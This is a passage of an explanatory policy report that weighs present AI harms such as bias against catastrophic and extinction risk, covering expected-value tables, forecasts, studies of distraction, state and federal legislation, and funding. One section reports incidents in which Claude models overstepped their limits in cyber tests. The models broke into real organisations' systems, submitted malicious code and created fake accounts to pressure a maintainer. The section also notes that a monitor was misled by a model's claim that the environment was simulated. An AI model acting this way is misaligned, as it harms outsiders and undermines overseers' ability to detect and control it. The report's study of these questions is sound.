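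But the industry has no single interest here. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that rival political funding groups, one set aligned with Anthropic and the other with OpenAI, are spending millions on candidates to shape AI rules. Concern about catastrophe has also created duties for companies, such as those in California's Senate Bill 53. Some warnings come from departing employees, such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who resigned publicly in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning seems unlikely to have been marketing for the company. Still, O'Donovan and colleagues' survey gives Ball's version of the charge some support, since so few of the researchers named extinction as their main worry.

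Even if AI leaders exaggerate the danger of AI out of self-interest, their motives don't determine how great the danger is. A firm that sells burglar alarms has reason to exaggerate burglary, but that doesn't change how many houses are burgled. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the leaders who now back a slowdown may have self-serving reasons, but still warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

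Motives should affect how far we trust testimony that we can't check, such as a report with its best evidence removed. They are a good reason to demand outside auditors and published data, but not to conclude that the risk is small. Researchers have used survey experiments to test the separate question of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

### AI as normal technology

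Narayanan and Kapoor gave the present-harms position its most developed theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They offer this view of AI as a controllable tool as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

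The prediction depends on a distinction between inventing a technology and using it. First, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it. People and firms adopt the products and learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws change to fit. Each stage can move only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. Our bank could buy a much better model tomorrow, but it would still have to connect the model to its records, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

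Safety is one reason for the delay. Prospect's 2025 account of the argument gives hospitals as an example. Epic, an American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan, it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Hospitals have good reason to test the next model for longer after a result like that.

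Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people confuse access to AI with use of it. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day. About 12% of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but the distinction still matters because a product can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly without changing how a hospital or a court works.

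On this view, control comes largely from outside the AI system. For example, a doctor who relies carelessly on a chatbot risks a malpractice suit. An AI system that redesigned itself would still face regulators and locked accounts, because it can't remove external limits by improving its own code. The guide describes control without alignment as possible and not "particularly hard", which many safety researchers would dispute.

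Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a policy of resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast it with nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Nonproliferation worked to a degree for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that relies on restricting access is vulnerable as soon as one capable model is released or leaked.

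Resilience means putting defences in many places. Governments can reduce the danger of an engineered virus by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. They can prepare for cyberattacks by paying experts to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures are useful whether or not an attacker uses AI, so they are worthwhile even if every forecast about AI is wrong. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. In that case, they expect its downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

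The history of computer security gives them some support. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the main defences were better software and faster repairs, not limits on who could own a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that the same could happen with AI.

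The theory partly supports putting present harms first. A review in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell notes that the argument against drastic laws does not extend to laws on "here-and-now harms" such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they should have made clearer that resilience is meant for diffuse risks as well as potential catastrophes. But they also want people to benefit from AI, and the 2025 guide describes their work to identify what holds back its adoption and which reforms might help. Some critics of the industry would rather stop AI's spread, and Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to calling AI normal at all.

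Resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation among many government agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for any of these. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier. If governments never build the hospital defences, "resilience first" will in practice mean doing very little.

### What faster progress would change

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first". But the early years of an ordinary technology and an extraordinary one could look much the same, so slow adoption in 2025 can't show which kind AI is.

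Narayanan and Kapoor treat the pace of AI adoption as an empirical question. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), they examine software engineering, the job where AI has advanced furthest. They divide it into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that works for the customer. AI has shortened the coding stage, but they argue that better models alone won't automate the other two. In a September Substack note, Narayanan added that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster.

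Research on AI itself may be different. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI #193*). The *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes a rapid takeoff, now expect AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI.

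The thesis allows for rapid invention with slow diffusion, so faster research alone does not refute it. But an AI laboratory is both the inventor and the first customer. It has no regulator to satisfy before its researchers adopt a new model, and it can reorganise their work within weeks. If AI sped up AI research enough, most of the change could happen inside these laboratories, where the limits on adoption are weakest. Misuse is a second exception, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

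Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, has changed. They said little about it in the 2025 guide because they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if such self-improvement were achieved. By July 2026, Narayanan was presenting the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind, though he was not very worried about it (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

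Narayanan went further in the September note. He wrote that fully automated self-improvement is where people could lose control of AI, and that it is arguably a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Although he is a leading defender of dealing with AI through ordinary policy, he would consider a precautionary rule against this danger, which has not yet harmed anyone.

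## What is the case for putting catastrophic risk first?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The statement did not rank extinction risk above other AI problems such as bias. It also gave no probability and proposed no policy, which probably made it easier to sign.

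Some researchers would put catastrophic risk first. They argue that a catastrophe could kill many people and be impossible to reverse, that safeguards take years to build, and that too few people are building them.

### Eight billion lives and three probabilities

The usual way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a likelier but smaller loss is expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive today. If AI had a 3% chance of killing them all, the expected loss would be 8 billion × 0.03, or 240 million lives. At 0.1% it would be 8 million, and at one in a million it would be 8,000. These figures are only weights for comparing policies, not predicted death tolls, since in this example either everyone dies or no one does.

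Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. One audits the software that hospitals use to rank patients for treatment, and would save 500 lives a year (an invented figure) for thirty years, or 15,000 in all. The other tries to prevent extinction. The last column of the table shows how much of the extinction risk the second programme would have to remove to match the audits.

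| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved if the risk falls by a tenth | Share of the risk to remove to match the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 million | 24 million | one part in 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 | about one part in 530 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 800 | impossible |

If the risk is 3%, the second programme is expected to save more lives than the first, even if it reduces the risk only slightly. It can't do so if the risk is one in a million, because eliminating that risk would save only 8,000 lives in expectation. The government therefore doesn't need a precise probability, but it needs to know roughly whether the risk is nearer to 1% or to one in a million.

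The case also depends on what the programme would achieve. For example, a grant that halved a 0.1% risk of extinction from an engineered virus would save an expected 4 million lives, while one that removed a hundredth of a 3% risk of extinction from loss of control would save 2.4 million. The smaller risk should then come first. A programme can also have no effect, however high the stakes, or it can backfire. Paul Christiano's work on training AI with human feedback was safety research, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

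This kind of calculation is easier when all the harms are deaths. To compare extinction with our bank's refusals, an official would have to decide how many wrongly refused loans are as bad as one death, and people will disagree about that even if they agree on every probability.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The victims of Robodebt eventually got refunds, but nothing could make up for extinction. If people permanently lost power over their future, there would be survivors, but by definition they could not regain it. Regulators usually learn from failures. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and changed the next aircraft, but regulators could not learn this way from a disaster that killed everyone.

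Whether a harm can be reversed can change a decision even when its probability stays the same. Suppose a new AI system has a 2% chance of a hidden fault that would do $100 billion of damage a year. A year of testing would find the fault, but the delay would cost the economy $10 billion. If people could repair the fault a year after release, the expected damage would be 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion, and it would make sense to release the system now. If they could never repair it, the damage would reach $1 trillion within ten years, and the expected loss would be $20 billion, twice the cost of the delay.

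This reasoning supports delay only if people learn something during it. If a year of testing could not reveal the fault, the delay would cost the economy $10 billion and leave the 2% chance unchanged.

Some present harms are irreversible too. A patient can die because a faulty formula kept them off a transplant list, and nobody can recall genetic data once it has leaked. But a society that survives can still correct the formula for the next patient.

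### Starting before there is proof

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties on credit scoring are due to apply in December 2027, unless they are delayed again. Lawyers already understood that problem, and the rules will still have taken more than six and a half years. If rules on loss of control over AI took as long, and dangerous systems arrived in three years, a government that waited for proof of the danger would act too late.

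Some safeguards also have to come before others. Christiano argues that AI companies can't safely slow down until they can keep their secrets, because a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He has claimed that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thinks fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Alignment may take longer, because nobody knows which method will work. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

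Early work on safeguards for today's language models may be wasted if the system that turns out to be dangerous works differently. Better security, trained inspectors and a duty to report incidents are less likely to be wasted because they would be useful with almost any kind of AI.

The case from neglectedness is that companies and countries have too little incentive to reduce catastrophic risk. A bank that refuses reliable borrowers loses their interest payments and may also be fined, so it has some reason of its own to fix its model. But a company gains no customers by slightly lowering the chance of extinction. A country that pays for safeguards protects every other country as well, so each has a reason to let others pay. If Christiano is right about the intruders, even two of the richest AI companies have spent too little on a basic precaution.

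This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because Britain and the US have since created institutes to test the most capable models, and in 2026 six large companies agreed to hire outside auditors. A lack of money also doesn't prove that more money would help. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey did not generally think that working on alignment was more valuable than working on other problems.

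### The people at risk may already be alive

Some philosophers hold longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a key moral priority. On this view, extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths because it also prevents every life that would have followed. Many people reject this, often because they doubt that anyone can owe much to people who may never exist. That objection does not affect the sums above, which leave out future people.

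If dangerous AI arrives soon, the argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 3% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.1% a year, close to the chance that a thirty-year-old in a rich country dies in a given year from all other causes combined. Someone who cared only about their own family could reasonably treat the risk as a priority.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September, told his audience that most of them would most likely die "because of an AI accident", as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his main claim, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and that people who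 wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

On a podcast a few days later, he said that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He was speaking for himself, not for the board. These are forecasts of takeover, so they shouldn't be multiplied by 8 billion to estimate deaths. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but that it would be terrible even if they didn't, because it would end human self-determination.

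The argument that catastrophic risk threatens people alive today depends on when superintelligence arrives. If Newport is right that it is many innovations away, and those take a century, almost everyone now living will be dead by then, and the case for putting catastrophic risk first would rest on later generations. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) finds that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their expectations of the impact AI will have by 2040, though a large impact need not be harmful.

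### Forecasts from one in a million to near certainty

The best-known attempt to forecast extinction carefully is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters. They worked in stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the results.

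The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so these figures exclude futures in which billions of people survive but are disempowered, which AI Impacts' survey included.

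Individual estimates varied much more widely than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Extinction would rank below the hospital audits in the table at the low end of that range and above almost anything else at the high end.

The experts and the superforecasters might still agree on some policies. The superforecasters were the sceptics in this tournament, but even their typical answer, a 0.38% chance, means an expected loss of about 30 million lives, so it does not justify ignoring the risk. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save about 300,000 lives in expectation.

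By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known, including some about AI progress, bioweapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, so their short-term records don't favour either group's forecasts for 2100. All the forecasts predate ChatGPT, which appeared a month after the tournament closed. Researchers later brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to find out why they disagreed.

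Estimates from famous researchers are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% for human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", as Chivers reported. Such lists are a poor guide to expert opinion because people get onto them by making striking statements. They also mix estimates of extinction with estimates of permanent loss of power, so two people with different numbers may not disagree.

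### Models that attacked real targets

Until recently, most evidence that AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended came from theory and staged tests. The evidence from 2026 includes the break-in at Hugging Face and cases in which Anthropic's models harmed or tried to harm real outsiders.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. After replaying the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity,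 it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

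The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July, this time with internet access switched on deliberately. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

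In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues. They put the model back into simulated versions of the test and asked it directly about what it was doing. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

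Together, the two investigations are good evidence that developers can't yet rely on models to stay within the limits people set. They also suggest that such failures are hard to catch. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its checks before release. One of its AI monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. When researchers hid Mythos 5's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half.

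The evidence that AI could cause extinction is much weaker. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The fake accounts in the British test were deceptive, but they also served the assigned task. The testers had asked for hacking and switched off the safeguards that normally block it. Neither investigation found a model trying to gain lasting power or resist shutdown, let alone a way for such a model to kill billions of people. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

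Christiano told his Toronto audience that the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". Whether that should alarm us depends on how often we would see the same things if nothing terrible were coming. Suppose that before 2026 someone put the chance of extinction at 3%, or odds of 3 to 97. If they think such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for extinction, their odds should become 6 to 97, or about 6%. If they think careless testing would produce as many incidents in either world, they should stay at 3%. Two people who accept every finding in both investigations can still disagree about how likely the incidents would be in each world.

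### When tiny chances justify anything

Critics suspect that the case for putting extinction first relies on the same trick as Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which the stakes are so large that the probability hardly matters. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives in return. You don't believe the promise, but you can't give it a probability of exactly zero. If you allow it one chance in a trillion, the expected benefit is still a trillion lives, so you should hand over the wallet, which most people find absurd.

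One reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that these probabilities aren't tiny. People sensibly insure their homes against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year. A 3% or even a 0.38% chance of everyone dying is likewise an ordinary reason to take precautions, provided that the estimate is roughly right.

Counting only people alive today also limits the stakes. If the risk of extinction is one in a million, the hospital audits rank above the extinction programme even if the programme would work perfectly. If we added ten million billion possible future people, the same risk would carry an expected loss of 10 billion lives, and reducing it would outrank nearly everything else. The objection is therefore much stronger against arguments that depend on the distant future.

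The same problem arises with a single grant. A $10 million project might lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million, which would save an expected 800 lives. Supporters reply that one vote rarely decides an election either, and that we should judge the whole effort. That is fair if there is some evidence that the effort lowers the risk. If an advocate made up the one-in-ten-million figure, we should give it little more weight than the stranger's promise.

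### Guesses as a basis for policy

A second objection is that the risk estimates are too speculative to use. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years at 20%, but added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a government should not restrict people on that basis.

A rough estimate of the risk may be enough to justify cheap measures. A programme that costs the same as the audits and removes one-thousandth of the risk would save an expected 240,000 lives on the experts' estimate of 3% and about 30,000 on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, compared with 15,000 from the audits. The audits would be the better choice only if the risk were below about 0.19%.

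The one part in a thousand is the harder number to defend, because nobody has measured how much an audit or a treaty lowers the chance of extinction. Researchers can at least measure whether a safeguard changes behaviour. When Anthropic built simulated versions of its incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The lower rates suggest progress, though Anthropic isn't sure how realistic the simulation was. The newer models did harm only when they said they believed, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Even with a reliable figure of this kind, a minister would not know whether the chance of extinction had fallen from 3% to 2% or hardly at all.

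### Precautions that cost lives or concentrate power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence, which it says would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. A halt would also harm people. Suppose that delaying AI research by a year delayed new medicines and so caused a million additional deaths (another invented figure). The delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who puts that chance at 3% would need the delay to remove 1/240 of the risk, which seems plausible. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would need it to remove an eighth, which is a lot to expect from one year. Forecasters' disagreement about the risk therefore matters a great deal for precautions with large downsides.

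The other worry is that precautions could concentrate power. To enforce a halt, somebody would have to inspect large data centres around the world and punish violators. Strict licences could protect the biggest AI companies from competition, and a government that reserved the most powerful systems for itself might use them against its own citizens. The specialists in the Delphi study put the centralisation of power among the most severe AI risks. A permanent dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so a badly designed precaution could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

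Supporters answer that a race also concentrates power, since whoever builds the first superintelligence could have an enormous advantage. They can also choose narrower precautions. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He thinks this would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, so it might not need a new world authority. He admits few people share his view. Outside audits and published incident reports carry even less danger of abuse, because they share information without giving anyone more control.

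But an auditor who finds a dangerous model can't protect anyone unless somebody has the authority to stop its release. If the risk is as high as Christiano thinks, governments probably need that authority, though they could abuse it. Legislators could make abuse less likely by requiring a court to approve each order and by letting the power expire unless they vote to renew it.

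## Does concern about existential risk draw attention away from present harms?

Another objection to putting catastrophic risk first, held by many people who work on bias and privacy, is that talk of extinction makes present harms harder to fix. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

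The hypothesis combines three claims. Warnings of extinction might make the public worry less about present harms, take up news coverage and legislative time, or move money and staff away from work on those harms. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might still care as much about bias while the only committee that handles AI spends its year on superintelligence. Researchers have tested the claim about public worry in large experiments, but the evidence on legislatures and money is mostly counts that were not designed to test the hypothesis.

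### What extinction headlines do to public worry

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the main experiments. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

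In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

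Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences between those two groups. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash means the article gives no result.

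| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, and in February they also made people more worried about immediate risks. The only result that points towards distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. A biased hiring tool may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but the effect did not recur in the larger June study. The margin of error there was about 0.3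 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

The article's title is therefore a little too strong, while its text more carefully reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated existential and immediate risks about equally on impact, which suggests that many did not use the scale to compare how bad the outcomes would be. They rated immediate risks clearly higher on capability and likelihood.

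Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for three years, and repeated warnings could have a larger effect or could lose their effect. The participants came from an online panel balanced for gender and ideology, not a random sample of the public. More importantly, ratings don't force a choice, and someone equally worried about bias and extinction may still have time to write to their representative about only one of them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

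A later survey did make people choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups.

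The survey suggests that extinction does not displace more concrete worries when people have to choose. But it did not test whether reading about extinction makes the other messages less persuasive. The method gives only relative scores, so the theme that came last might still persuade many people. The survey also left out bias, privacy and explainability, and the success of messages about jobs and children is weak evidence about whether the public would support an audit of a bank's loan model.

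The team includes campaigners, and its members work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want public pressure for rules that reduce AI risks, including extinction, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children because those themes are more likely to get people to act. If others in AI safety follow this advice, worry about extinction will increase publicity for some present harms, though it may not produce the laws that victims of those harms most need.

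### News coverage and legislative time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result is about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A new topic can crowd others off a full agenda, even if it doesn't displace a person's other worries. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks were on subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered both kinds of risk at length.

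News coverage of AI has given existential risk less attention than critics of that concern might expect. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to extract the 47,731 harms that the articles described, and sorted these into six categories. Societal risks ranked first, legal and rights-related risks second, and existential risks fifth. The researchers could not collect most of the articles they looked for, often because of paywalls, so the ranking may not hold for subscription newspapers.

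The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage also varied with political leaning. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about its social, economic and environmental effects. Both papers compare countries and outlets, but testing for distraction would require following the same outlets over time to see whether stories about bias became rarer as stories about extinction became more common.

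Even that test would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything related to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT drew interest and investment to generative AI, and that concern about existential risk followed. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were also more common in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before. This doesn't rule out distraction, since searches might have risen further without the warnings.

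In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 684 AI-specific federal laws, bills, orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They used the same 24 risk categories as the Delphi study, so the categories match this report's five issues only roughly.

| Issue | Category | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe detailed measures |
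|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 |
| Data privacy | loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Adversarial robustness | security vulnerabilities | 332 | 73 |
| Adversarial robustness | lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Bias | unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Bias | unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| Existential risk | dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
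| Existential risk | misalignment | 38 | 10 |

Misalignment had the fewest mentions in the documents. Discrimination had fewer mentions than dangerous capabilities, but the latter category also includes misuse by criminals. The documents include bills that never passed and omit most general laws on discrimination or privacy. The counts also combine six years, so they can't show whether mentions of bias fell as mentions of misalignment rose.

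They also stop before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the model's hacking abilities caused a "remarkable shift" in the American policy debate, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks. No one seems to have published a count showing whether Congress or federal agencies have spent less time on present harms since then.

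The record of the American states is more useful, because broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have lost ground there. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills affecting private companies in 2025. About 21% were on employment or high-stakes automated decisions, and about 8% were on AI safety or frontier models. Yet no state passed a new broad law on high-stakes decisions that year. By July 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) was describing the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had heavily cut back its 2024 law, the best known of these.

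There seem to be too few laws on catastrophic risk to have pushed aside laws on bias. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws in the first half of 2026, and only one state, Illinois, was about to enact a frontier-model law. Most of the attention that bias lost went to another present harm, that of companion chatbots. Fourteen of the new laws covered them, mainly to protect children and people at risk of self-harm. Gluck and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to broad laws to industry and free-market advocates, who said such laws would stifle innovation. Babwah Brennen also cites federal pressure, since President Trump's December 2025 order threatened state AI laws but spared those on child safety, which gave legislators a reason to choose that subject.

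Connecticut provides the best evidence that concern about existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes how the state's legislators, after two failed attempts at a comprehensive law, passed a narrower one with rules on frontier developers, chatbots and young people. But the frontier part is small. Babwah Brennen notes that it protects whistleblowers and does not require risk assessments or audits. New York enacted a frontier-model law in 2025, and its Senate still passed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

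Legislators can also trade one kind of rule for another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to hire licensed auditors. For three years, it would also bar states from regulating how AI models are developed, though they could still regulate how people use AI. A state rule on how employers use hiring software would therefore probably survive, but one requiring developers to test for bias before release might not.

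The draft is the clearest example of how action on catastrophic risk could weaken protection against present harms. But it is hard to blame concern about extinction for the ban on state rules, because a year earlier senators had considered and rejected a much broader ten-year ban that was not tied to safety duties. Some people who worry about advanced AI also oppose accepting a ban in exchange for such duties. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI, objected that states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

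### Money and staff

Charitable spending on AI safety is growing very fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. It expects Longview Philanthropy to give $350 million, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, to give $250 million. These amounts add up to about $1.6 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Many of the figures are guesses based on public information, and the totals may count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

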